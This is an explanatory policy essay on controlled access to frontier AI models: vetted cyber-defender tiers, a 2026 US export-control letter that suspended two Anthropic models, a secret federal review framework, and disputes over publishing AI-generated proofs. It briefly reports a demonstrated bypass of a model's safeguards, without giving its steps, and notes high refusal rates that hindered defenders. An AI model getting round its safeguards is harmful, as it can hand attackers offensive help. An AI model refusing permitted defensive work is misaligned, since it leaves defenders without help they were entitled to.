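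Access also affects competition between the partners and other firms. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that security firms now compete partly on which models they can use. A firm with early access can offer its customers something its rivals can't, and the AI company decides which firm gets that advantage. OpenAI says a purchase does not guarantee access. Anthropic's published criteria improve on the situation in April, since a rejected firm can now see what evidence it lacked. But both companies still apply their own criteria, and OpenAI's include a judgement about whether the applicant can strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which could favour almost anyone.

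### Open weights and the head start

Limiting access to one model doesn't stop people from using a comparable model whose weights anyone can download. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, so as early as December 2026, and warned that those companies might release them without safeguards.

Limits on easier tasks may already be pointless. After someone reported a way around one of Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic (2026) tested what other models could do with the same material. Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model, could identify the same flaws. Every model tested, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the report's one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic argued that the technique had exposed nothing unique to Mythos. That is a fair defence of Fable's safeguards, but it also means that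 Fable was blocking some work that an attacker could do elsewhere. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across frontier models, so on tasks like these the restrictions hindered defenders without hindering attackers.

Supporters of differential access can accept all of this, because they only wanted to give defenders time to repair the most important software before attackers get the capability too. Whether that justifies the restrictions depends on how much defenders repair before open-weight models catch up.

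### What defenders have fixed so far

Mozilla got the best result. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. The comparison is rough, since the two releases contained different code and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time. Still, Mozilla fixed these flaws before the public could use a model that strong.

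Glasswing partners together found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks. Anthropic's updates don't include a total for how many the partners have fixed.

Better figures exist for Anthropic's own scanning of open-source software. Openwall (2026), which hosts a mailing list for security engineers, recorded that by 22 May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to maintainers, who had patched 97. By 2 November, according to Anthropic's dashboard (2026), those totals had risen to 5,087 reported and 629 patched. The share patched had doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number of reported flaws still unpatched had tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Some of those reports are recent, some may be false alarms, and Anthropic may have missed some repairs. Its models had also produced nearly 38,000 candidate flaws, of which outside firms had reviewed 6,376.

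In June, Schneier (2026) objected in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was withholding the details and asking people to trust it. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of an unpatched flaw. It now publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding so that outsiders can check the details against it later. VulnCheck, a security company, questioned whether the flaws were as severe as Claude rated them. Anthropic's May figures partly support this doubt. Of 1,752 findings that Mythos rated high or critical, reviewers confirmed 91% as real flaws but only 62% as that severe.

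Repair is the slow step, and a better model does not necessarily speed it up. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow its reports down because they needed more time to design patches. Companies using Claude Security with Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference mostly to the fact that those companies were repairing their own code, while open-source projects usually rely on volunteers. OpenAI reports that human reviewers had marked more than 70,000 findings from its code scanner, Codex Security, as fixed by June. But Codex Security is available to far more users than the defenders approved for OpenAI's restricted models, so those repairs are not evidence for restricting access.

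OpenAI mostly reports what its restricted models have discovered. GPT-5.6-Cyber found two flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, which together let an attacker corrupt memory and escape one of its protective barriers. OpenAI reported them to Google, which has issued a fix. The model also found more than 400 flaws in the kernel of a popular operating system, which OpenAI was still working to disclose and repair in August. Neither company's announcements include how many applicants it rejected or how many approved users it later caught misusing a model, so outsiders can't judge how well the vetting works.

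## When does a government decide who may ask?

AI companies choose who may use their strongest models only as long as their governments let them. In June 2026 the US government intervened twice in two weeks. It used an existing export-control law to order Anthropic to block foreigners from using two models, which left nobody able to use them, and it asked OpenAI to offer a new model to a small group before the public. Congress has never given the government a general power to license AI models, and an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June disclaimed one.

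### Executive Order 14409

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, is mostly about defending government computers, but section 3 deals with access to AI models. It gave several agencies 60 days to build a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities and to set a threshold above which a model is a covered frontier model. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. Agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer might learn that its model is covered without learning why. Because the test concerns only cyber capabilities, a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone design a pathogen would not be covered.

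The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building counts as covered. It can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners", and it can work with the government to choose those partners. Under the order, the 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, though news reports often describe them as ending when the public gets it. The order doesn't limit how long the partners may have the model before the public does.

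Under the last clause of section 3, nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance for new AI models. Just Security, a law and policy site, argues that the president could not lawfully have imposed one anyway, because the order invokes no statute that would allow it. But the clause does not limit the government's powers under other laws, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of them.

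The government was already testing models before release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the National Institute of Standards and Technology had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The order added the secret threshold, put the NSA in charge of applying it, and gave officials a say in who else could use a model early. The Congressional Research Service also points out that a voluntary scheme has gaps if a major developer declines to take part or if the review is too short to find the risks. If developers take part, sensitive details about their models accumulate on federal computers, where spies may look for them.

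### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, days after Fable 5's public release. Lutnick ordered the company not to give Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NewsTimes (2026). He did not explain why the restriction was necessary. Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply, according to the *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), a brief from Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that later sued for records of how the government reviews AI models.

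Lutnick used what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter. Companies can usually check published rules to see whether a product needs an export licence. In an "is informed" letter, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, privately tells a single company that a certain kind of transaction now needs a licence. The requirement applies at once, without the public notice and comment that usually come before a new rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, and calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

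The letter also covered "deemed exports", which occur when someone releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the US. Showing controlled source code to an Indian engineer on a temporary visa in San Francisco, for example, legally counts as exporting it to India. Permanent residents of the US don't count as foreign. So Anthropic could not let its own foreign staff or the foreign employees of an American customer use the models.

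Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign. A company's account doesn't show the nationality of the employee using it, and Anthropic says it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people. It switched both models off for everyone and left its other models running.

Officials and allies made the government's reason public. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, as saying that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a way around Fable's safeguards. Press reports identified the partner as Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Sacks said that the bypass gave users something like a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A senior White House official called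 the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said this had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find, and that the government had given it only verbal evidence. It also argued that no developer can make a model impossible to trick, so if one narrow bypass were enough to recall a model, nobody could release a new one. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, as long as it used a transparent process set out in statute.

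Anthropic's later tests with other models, including a small one of its own, support its account of that demonstration, but they can't show whether the government knew of something worse. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" and not on a phone call. But according to S&P Global (2026), when members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that another part of the Commerce Department assesses models. He also said that the letter had gone out without the review by other departments that the rules for ordinary licences require. Since the government has not published its evaluation, outsiders have to choose between Sacks's description and Anthropic's. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the White House to lift the controls.

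Some people suspected that the government was acting on a grudge against Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, and the two were still in court over it. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities, and that the defence secretary celebrated the letter. This gives the suspicion some support, but Amazon's warning would have worried even an administration that had no quarrel with Anthropic.

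The government restored access in stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Restoring the less restricted model first makes sense if the danger depends on who is asking, which is also the reasoning behind the companies' tiers. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether, citing BIS's evaluation of the risks the models "now presented", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks proactively and deal with them, according to a letter that DW describes. Anthropic reopened Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July.

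### Is an answer an export?

Lutnick's letter cited two legal provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other applies when an item might end up with military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the worry about foreign intelligence services had a factual basis, given how well the models could hack. But a rule about foreign military intelligence is a strange basis for denying access to civilians in Canada.

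A more basic doubt is whether anyone exported anything. Fable's users get only text back, and the weights never leave Anthropic's computers. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS concluded that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, and cloud companies have relied on those opinions ever since. In January the House passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the law doesn't already cover it.

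The government has two decent replies. The first concerns distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers to an enormous number of questions. If enough answers let a foreign laboratory rebuild much of the model, giving access may amount to handing over the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds by comparing models to ordinary software. An engineer can laboriously work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the rules expressly exclude finished programs from the definition of a deemed export. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should lead to a different result for models.

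The second reply is that the model's answer is itself the export. The rules define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, and those items may include tools for cyberattacks. Rozenshtein thinks this definition arguably covers some of what a model writes.

Treating answers as exports is the stronger reply because it targets only dangerous answers, but it therefore supports controls on only those answers. To justify shutting out every foreigner, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers, which the two sides disputed. The letter did not mention particular answers.

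Legion LegalTech, a US company with employees in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5. On 23 June it asked a federal judge to vacate the directive, claiming that the government had exceeded the export-control statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which removed the immediate harm, but the legal theory behind them could still be used in another letter.

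### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day the government let chosen organisations back onto Mythos 5. About 20 companies could use GPT-5.6, and Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved their participation. OpenAI described the government's role more mildly, saying it was limiting the preview at the government's request and had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. According to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*, the company did not want this arrangement to become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders.

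The administration cleared the model for a broad launch on 8 July, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The centre, a liberal think tank, argues that a company is not free to refuse a government request when the government has just shut down a rival's models. People on the right made the same complaint. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the order an approval regime that was voluntary in name only.

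No legal order required OpenAI to agree. It may have done so to keep good relations with the government, and the delay was short. But when a congressman asked in July how the government could get the next developer to come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's pathway. A developer can still decline, but it risks a letter like Anthropic's.

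### Seven unpublished pages

The administration finished the framework by 1 August but did not publish it. It invited selected companies to a meeting about the framework on 4 August. An unnamed White House official told Axios that the administration would not "broadcast" a document to everybody just because it was unclassified.

Outsiders know about the framework mostly from Axios's sources, whose accounts Protect Democracy collects in its brief. The framework reportedly applies to closed models whose advanced capabilities could threaten national security, without clearly defining either term, and excludes models with openly available weights. During the 30-day review, the developer would hold the model in a high-security environment, log access to it, and restrict its own employees from using it. If that is right, the framework limits what a developer may ask its own unreleased model, in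 addition to deciding which customers may ask. The companies' tiers don't limit the developer's own use.

On 7 August, Protect Democracy requested the text from four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records, subject to exemptions. It also asked who was taking part and what legal authority the government was using. On 1 September it sued, asking the court to make the agencies produce the records or justify withholding them by the end of the month.

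The answer came on 30 October. The government had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every page. It supplied an index that describes each record without revealing its contents, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises:

| Records | What they are | Main grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The framework, seven pages, dated 31 July | National security; a cybersecurity statute; privilege |
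| 1 | A draft executive order, seven pages, dated 24 May, which the government cites as its record of legal authority | Privilege |
| 28 | Messages telling AI companies which trusted partners may use a covered model early | National security; the same statute; commercial confidentiality |

The national-security exemption protects information that the government has properly classified. In August, though, the official had called the framework unclassified, and the White House had already discussed it with companies. Either somebody classified it later or the official was speaking imprecisely. A judge could ask which, but as of early November Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the government's grounds.

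The index helps explain who chose the partners. The government says it derived them from confidential customer lists that it received for national-security purposes, and the 28 messages identify partners "cleared" for access. It seems that companies supplied the names and officials approved them, which fits both Axios's and OpenAI's accounts of the GPT-5.6 preview. The messages run from 25 June to 17 September, so the government was clearing partners before the framework existed and continued after it was finished.

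### What could the government safely publish?

The White House defends secrecy by arguing that the tests could contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. This is a persuasive reason to keep the tests themselves secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to score just below the threshold. A foreign intelligence service could learn which kinds of attack worry the NSA most, which could draw its attention to them even if the test contains no attack code.

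But the order covers the test and the framework in separate paragraphs, and it requires only the testing process to be classified. Tech Policy Press proposes that officials keep the tests secret and publish a simpler screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review. A developer might keep a model just under a public computing limit, but the government could discourage that by reserving the right to test smaller models too.

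Keeping the partners' names secret also has some merit. Thieves could use a list of organisations with early access to a strong hacking model to choose whose accounts to steal. Some of the names may also be commercial secrets. But Anthropic itself announced several of its first Glasswing partners, so disclosure must be acceptable in some cases. The government could publish the criteria for choosing partners and the number in each industry without naming anyone.

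Secrecy puts people who had no part in the meetings at a disadvantage. A new company that the White House didn't invite on 4 August hasn't seen the review's rules, so it can't plan its releases around them as its larger competitors can. Customers don't know whether a model they plan to build on could be delayed. Protect Democracy's brief adds that California legislators were voting on AI standards without knowing what the federal standards were.

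The Center for American Progress warns that, under secret rules, officials could give the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. It offers no evidence that anyone has done this. Still, early access is valuable, the administration has feuded publicly with one of the companies it reviews, and outsiders cannot check whom it has approved. An inspector or a congressional committee with access to the names could check for favouritism without publishing them.

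Hiding the legal authority is the hardest to justify. The government claimed only privilege for that record, which protects presidential communications, internal deliberation and lawyers' advice. Officials need candid advice, but they could keep that advice private and still name the statute they rely on.

### Users and governments abroad

Foreign users have the least say in these decisions. The June letter cut off all of them, including those in allied countries, and CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic affairs, says the cutoff angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground. Christakis replies in *The Anthropic episode* that Europeans should not read the letter as a deliberate "kill switch" against them, since it may have reflected a real security concern. Christakis is probably right about the motive, but a hospital in Lyon that had built Fable into its systems would still have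 lost access to it.

The White House has refused to say whether any allied governments are trusted partners under the framework. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that, as of mid-October, it was also unclear whether companies may share covered models with foreign governments at all. This matters particularly to Britain, whose AI Security Institute tested Fable's safeguards before the June launch by arrangement with Anthropic. If the framework reserves the first 30 days for the US government, the institute may have to wait, or may not see some models before release.

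Like the companies' tiers, the framework can't reach Chinese models whose weights people can download.

### Is limiting access a limit on speech?

In the 1990s the US restricted the export of encryption software, and programmers who wanted to publish their code challenged the rules. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that took part in those challenges, says they helped establish that the First Amendment protects code as speech. It argues that limits on access to AI raise the same concerns because people now use it to learn and express themselves.

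The comparison is imperfect because the programmers of the 1990s wanted to publish something they had written, while Anthropic keeps its weights secret and sells the use of them. Users may have the better claim. Someone who asks Fable to explain a court ruling or help with a novel is seeking information or preparing to speak, and the June shutdown stopped these uses along with any hacking. The claim is weaker for working attack code, whose main purpose is to make a computer do something.

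The government could answer that it restricted only foreigners, and that Americans lost access because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart. The First Amendment gives foreigners abroad little or no protection. But many of the foreign nationals covered by the letter live in the US, and the effect on Americans was easy to foresee. A judge who took the speech claim seriously would probably ask why the government had not demanded narrower measures first. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) makes a similar complaint about policy: the US has no proportionate remedy when someone finds a security problem in a model.

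Statutes may offer a way to argue the point without settling what the Constitution requires. The law behind most US economic sanctions bars the president from using it to control "informational materials", and Legion argues that Fable and its answers qualify. Lutnick relied on a different law, which has no such bar. But the export rules exempt software that is already widely available, and the Harvard Law Review essay says Anthropic could plausibly rely on that exemption.

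Another objection concerns the answers users get once access returns. According to speechmap's *Algorithmic Prior Restraint*, Fable came back on 1 July with safety filters whose thresholds the Commerce Department had reviewed in private. A prior restraint is a government limit on speech before anyone speaks, and US courts are especially suspicious of them. Speechmap objects that there was no published standard for the filters and no way to appeal against them.

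If the filters only block help with cyberattacks, this is a modest restriction, and Anthropic had similar filters before the government got involved. But officials could use the same private negotiations to ask for limits on political subjects. The Center for American Progress thinks this is easy to imagine, since the administration has already issued an order against "woke AI". Publishing the list of subjects that the filters block would let people check whether it includes political ones, and it wouldn't help anyone write an attack.

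## Must the answers be published?

Publication becomes a serious question when an AI's answer matters to many people besides the one who asked. People don't generally expect an AI company to publish its answers about a user's rash or tax return. In autumn 2026, however, OpenAI had hundreds of new mathematical results from an unreleased model, and many mathematicians disagreed with the company about what it owed them.

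A publication rule could require four different things. Each has its own audience and a sensible deadline:

| What to publish | Who needs it | When |
|---|---|---|
| The answer | Anyone who could check it, use it, or come to harm by not knowing it | When the asker announces it or acts on it |
| The question, with any material supplied | People judging how much of the answer the asker already had (an auditor, if the material is private) | With the answer |
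| The method: the model, the computing used, the reasoning, the failed attempts | People deciding how far to trust the answer | With the answer |
| The fact that someone asked | Anyone who might otherwise never hear of an unwelcome answer | Before the answer arrives |

### From one proof to 722 manuscripts

On 8 September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a $1 million prize problem about the equations for flowing fluids. The mathematicians in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) thought the 166-page proof was correct but had learned very little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said the paper was "not written for humans". Three days after the release, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a statement criticising the AI companies' goals.

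On 21 September, OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the same model had resolved more than 100 other long-standing problems. It gave no details, so a doctoral student could no longer be sure that the problem in their thesis was still open. News that an answer exists, even without the answer itself, can also set off a race. OpenAI says it tried its model on the Millennium Prize problems, which include Navier–Stokes, only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one. It then spent millions of dollars on computing, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*.

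*Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) recommends that AI labs publish significant results as soon as possible, in repositories that no AI lab controls. With each result, the lab should give the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. When it releases many results at once, it should also explain how it chose the problems and state how many of similar difficulty the model failed to solve. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) issued this advice on 29 September, after collecting more than 600 replies from mathematicians. OpenAI had asked several mathematicians to form an advisory board, but they set up AGMAI as an independent group instead. Its nine members are unpaid and have no power over any company's decisions.

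When nobody yet understands a proof, AGMAI wants the lab to search the literature for earlier versions of its ideas, rewrite the proof in the normal style of a mathematics paper, and help pay for the work of understanding it. AGMAI also asked labs to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use. Outsiders can read the prompts given to such a model but can't rerun them. Meta's Muse Spark avoids this difficulty. It helped mathematicians solve five open problems through an ordinary chat window, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026).

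OpenAI followed much of this advice on 6 October. It released 722 manuscripts covering 372 families of results, with summaries of the reasoning and estimates of the computing used, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. An average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI also disclosed that it had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, which lets readers estimate how often it failed as well as see where it succeeded. If each family answers about one problem, the model succeeded on about one in eleven.

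The next day, the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) called the release "a demonstration of power" and pointed out that OpenAI had ignored AGMAI's request not to test such problems on internal models.

### Three routes on one day

On 26 October OpenAI announced three more sets of results and released each differently, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. It published the mathematics outright, for anyone to explain. It also published its disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption in computer science about how slowly any algorithm must solve certain problems, but asked outside experts to write the explanation. In physics, it gave five physicists led by David Gross a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, which describes forces between particles, is mathematically well defined, and let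 them decide when to release the proof.

OpenAI called the output "raw research data" and the experts "shepherds", according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI announces three ‘major’ scientific discoveries in math, computer science and physics*. The computer scientists included two of the people who proposed the hypothesis in 1999. They stressed in an open letter that taking part did not mean certifying the result. One of them, Ryan Williams, said they had signed no confidentiality agreement and would not be paid, as smartmania.cz's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* reports.

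A day earlier, AGMAI had advised companies not to choose who sees results first. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* lists AGMAI's reasons as unequal access, borrowed reputation and biased selection. The chosen readers get a head start on further work, the company gains credibility from their names, and it may pick people who already like it. The physics route had all three problems. The computer science route mostly avoided unequal access because everybody could read the output at once.

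### The Yang–Mills hold

OpenAI's model wrote the Yang–Mills proof on 9 September, according to the company's announcement, which is quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, a post on a physics blog hosted by Columbia University. The company finished translating the proof into Lean, the proof-checking language, on 16 October. On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking whether the definitions in the Lean code matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics.

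The committee accepted the proof on 10 November and published the code, about a million lines. It withheld the version in ordinary language, which its members did "not claim to fully understand", according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. It released the rest on 25 November, 30 days after OpenAI's announcement and 11 weeks after the model wrote the proof.

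In their statement that day, Douglas and colleagues defended the delay. A computer can check whether a formal proof is valid, but people must judge whether the theorem it proves is the one announced. OpenAI's formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. It also complained that OpenAI's material did not properly credit the earlier work the proof relies on. The committee thinks both problems justify holding a proof for a short, fixed period so that it can be released with an account of what it does and doesn't establish. But it conceded that the group applying such a policy should not also set it. Until physicists have discussed the matter openly, the committee will release whatever it receives and mark it as unassessed.

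The Columbia blog replies in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that a month of secrecy left nobody able to challenge OpenAI's public claims. The committee had compared its hold to the few days moderators spend examining a paper before it appears on arXiv, the online archive where mathematicians and physicists post papers before peer review. One reader of the blog answered that a fairer comparison would be moderators who posted extraordinary titles and abstracts but withheld the papers.

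This objection is right about the order of events. The committee's reasons support checking a proof before releasing it, but not announcing it before the check was finished. OpenAI could have stayed quiet until then, though the news might have leaked. OpenAI deserves most of the blame because the committee did not write the announcement.

The committee had less reason to withhold the written proof once the code was public. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* reports that within hours other groups were using AI agents to derive similar explanations from the code. The post also disputes that the theorem meets the terms of the Millennium Prize problem. The committee's tests suggest that it does, and since November anyone with the expertise has been able to examine the material and judge.

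### What publication achieves

The best argument for publishing answers is that other people can find mistakes in them. The day after the October release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. Only about 42% of the main results had a version in Lean at that point, so readers had to check the rest themselves.

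Lean doesn't remove the need for readers either. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean code for Navier–Stokes doesn't match the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The team could find the mismatch only because both the code and the paper were public. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that mathematicians at a Royal Society meeting on 29 October thought secrecy made needless errors more likely and could create an illusion of progress.

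Publication also lets people claim credit. Experts told Scientific American that two of OpenAI's earlier results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. One expert, Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University, said that OpenAI had in effect plagiarised his work. OpenAI had originally said the problems had seen no progress for at least a decade, and later corrected this. It seeks no academic credit for the October discoveries, and has asked the expert groups to make sure that earlier researchers get theirs. That is a decent concession, but it leaves other people to find the earlier work. The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and a lab with a model this capable could have searched the literature for such work before it announced anything.

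Publishing the question can also help settle who deserves credit for the answer. After the Navier–Stokes release, an academic working with an Anthropic researcher suggested that OpenAI's model might have drawn on his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies. Readers could check the full prompts to see whether anyone had given the model his ideas, but not whether its training data included them, so publishing the prompts might not end the dispute.

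Secrecy also gives a private advantage, since whoever holds an unpublished answer can build on it before anyone else. In mathematics this mostly means a head start on the next paper. The stakes are higher for the Exponential Time Hypothesis. If it is false, that could lead to faster algorithms for databases and computational biology, and a company that learned this a year early could be the first to sell them.

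An answer is easy to copy and may be useful to millions of people. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, told NPR that a deeper understanding of Navier–Stokes could improve models of turbulence and of lift in aircraft. But engineers would need that understanding as well as the proof, so AGMAI wants labs to pay for explanations of the answers as well as publish them.

### The case against a general duty

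A duty to publish every answer would reduce the incentive to pay for them, which matters more when answers are expensive. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports ten new results, found in August with computing that would have cost customers roughly $2,000. At about $200 a result, excluding the cost of building the model, plenty of people would still ask. The effort on the Millennium problems cost millions, and a company with no prospect of fame or profit might not have undertaken it.

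Most queries also contain something private, and an answer that makes sense only alongside that material would expose it too. The public gains nothing from most of these answers, so even a strong supporter of openness would want the duty to begin only when there was some public interest, such as a public announcement or a risk to other people. (Officials' questions raise separate issues because people can request government records, and dangerous answers need rules of their own.)

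A general duty could also bury the important answers under the rest. arXiv has already had to limit what it receives. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, gives its monthly submissions:

| Month | Submissions |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 |
| September 2024 | 20,569 |
| September 2026 | 40,363 |

In the last of these months, staff and volunteer moderators also received almost 9,000 support tickets. On 1 October arXiv limited each person to two new submissions a month, calling the cap a stopgap while it improved its tools and worked out good practice.

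Submissions still rose to about 42,000 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). October is a day longer than September, so the daily rate hardly changed. It might have risen more without the cap, but limiting each person's submissions can't do much to hold down the total if the number of people submitting keeps growing.

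Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv now sets the pace of science by how much time its volunteer moderators have, and that even rejected papers count towards an author's submission limit. A researcher with three good results in October has to hold one back. The objection is fair in that researcher's case, but moderators have limited time, and arXiv has to ration it somehow.

The cap also conflicts with AGMAI's advice to use independent repositories. At two a month, one person would need just over 30 years to post OpenAI's 722 manuscripts on arXiv. OpenAI put them on GitHub, a commercial site for sharing code, and says it is exploring community-hosted repositories. Those would need funding, which could reasonably come from the companies whose models produce the manuscripts.

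### Patents, investors and drug trials

Other fields have older disclosure rules, and of these, patent law rewards the discloser most. An inventor describes an invention well enough for a skilled person to make and use it, and in return can stop others from using it, normally until 20 years after the application. Patent offices usually publish applications after 18 months, although governments can keep some secret.

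A patent is a trade, though, and an inventor who prefers secrecy can decline it. The trade also suits AI answers poorly. Nobody can patent a mathematical proof, and a US appeals court held in 2022 that only a human being can be an inventor, so a person who merely passed on a model's idea might not qualify. Even where a patent is possible, 20 years of exclusive use is a lot for the public to grant in return for an answer that cost $200 to find. The trade makes more sense for a drug, because testing a molecule in people costs much more than finding it.

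The US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted Regulation FD, for "fair disclosure", in 2000 to stop listed companies from tipping off favoured analysts and investors. A company that deliberately gives such people important information that the public lacks must tell the public at the same time, or promptly if the disclosure was accidental. It can still share information with someone who agrees to keep it confidential, and the regulation does not require it to reveal what it has told nobody.

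A similar rule for AI answers would let a lab keep a proof to itself, but once it showed the proof to chosen outsiders, it would have to show everyone. This is close to AGMAI's advice of 25 October. But if the rule had the same exception for confidential recipients, the Yang–Mills committee could have kept its month of private access by signing a confidentiality agreement. The rule would also not stop a lab from using its own answers in secret, and it might lead labs to consult fewer outsiders.

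Drug trials have a stricter rule, because companies used to publish the trials that went well and leave out many that didn't. A 2007 US law requires sponsors of most drug trials after the earliest phase to list each trial on a public register near its start. They must also post a summary of the results, whether or not the drug worked, usually within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome. Sponsors can delay posting results while they seek approval for a new drug. Many have posted results late or not at all, and regulators have rarely punished them, so a reporting duty needs someone to enforce it.

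A register like those used for clinical trials would work well for large, planned consultations. If OpenAI had listed its 4,000 problems before giving them to the model, outsiders could have counted the failures without relying on the company. But a register would work badly for ordinary use, since nobody could register every question people ask a chatbot. The moral basis is also different, because volunteers in a trial accept risks partly so that other people can learn from the result, and a query to a model usually involves no volunteers.

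### A drug that will fail

Suppose a listed drug company has three candidates for the same disease. It gives a model its unpublished laboratory data and asks which will fail. The model picks the second, because the body will turn it into a compound that damages the heart. The company has planned a large trial of that drug but has not enrolled anyone. Under the three rules, it would have these duties:

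| Rule | On receiving the answer | What would create a duty |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | None | Applying to patent a safer version, which means describing the new molecule but not the prediction |
| Regulation FD | None | Telling a fund manager about the prediction, which means telling the public too |
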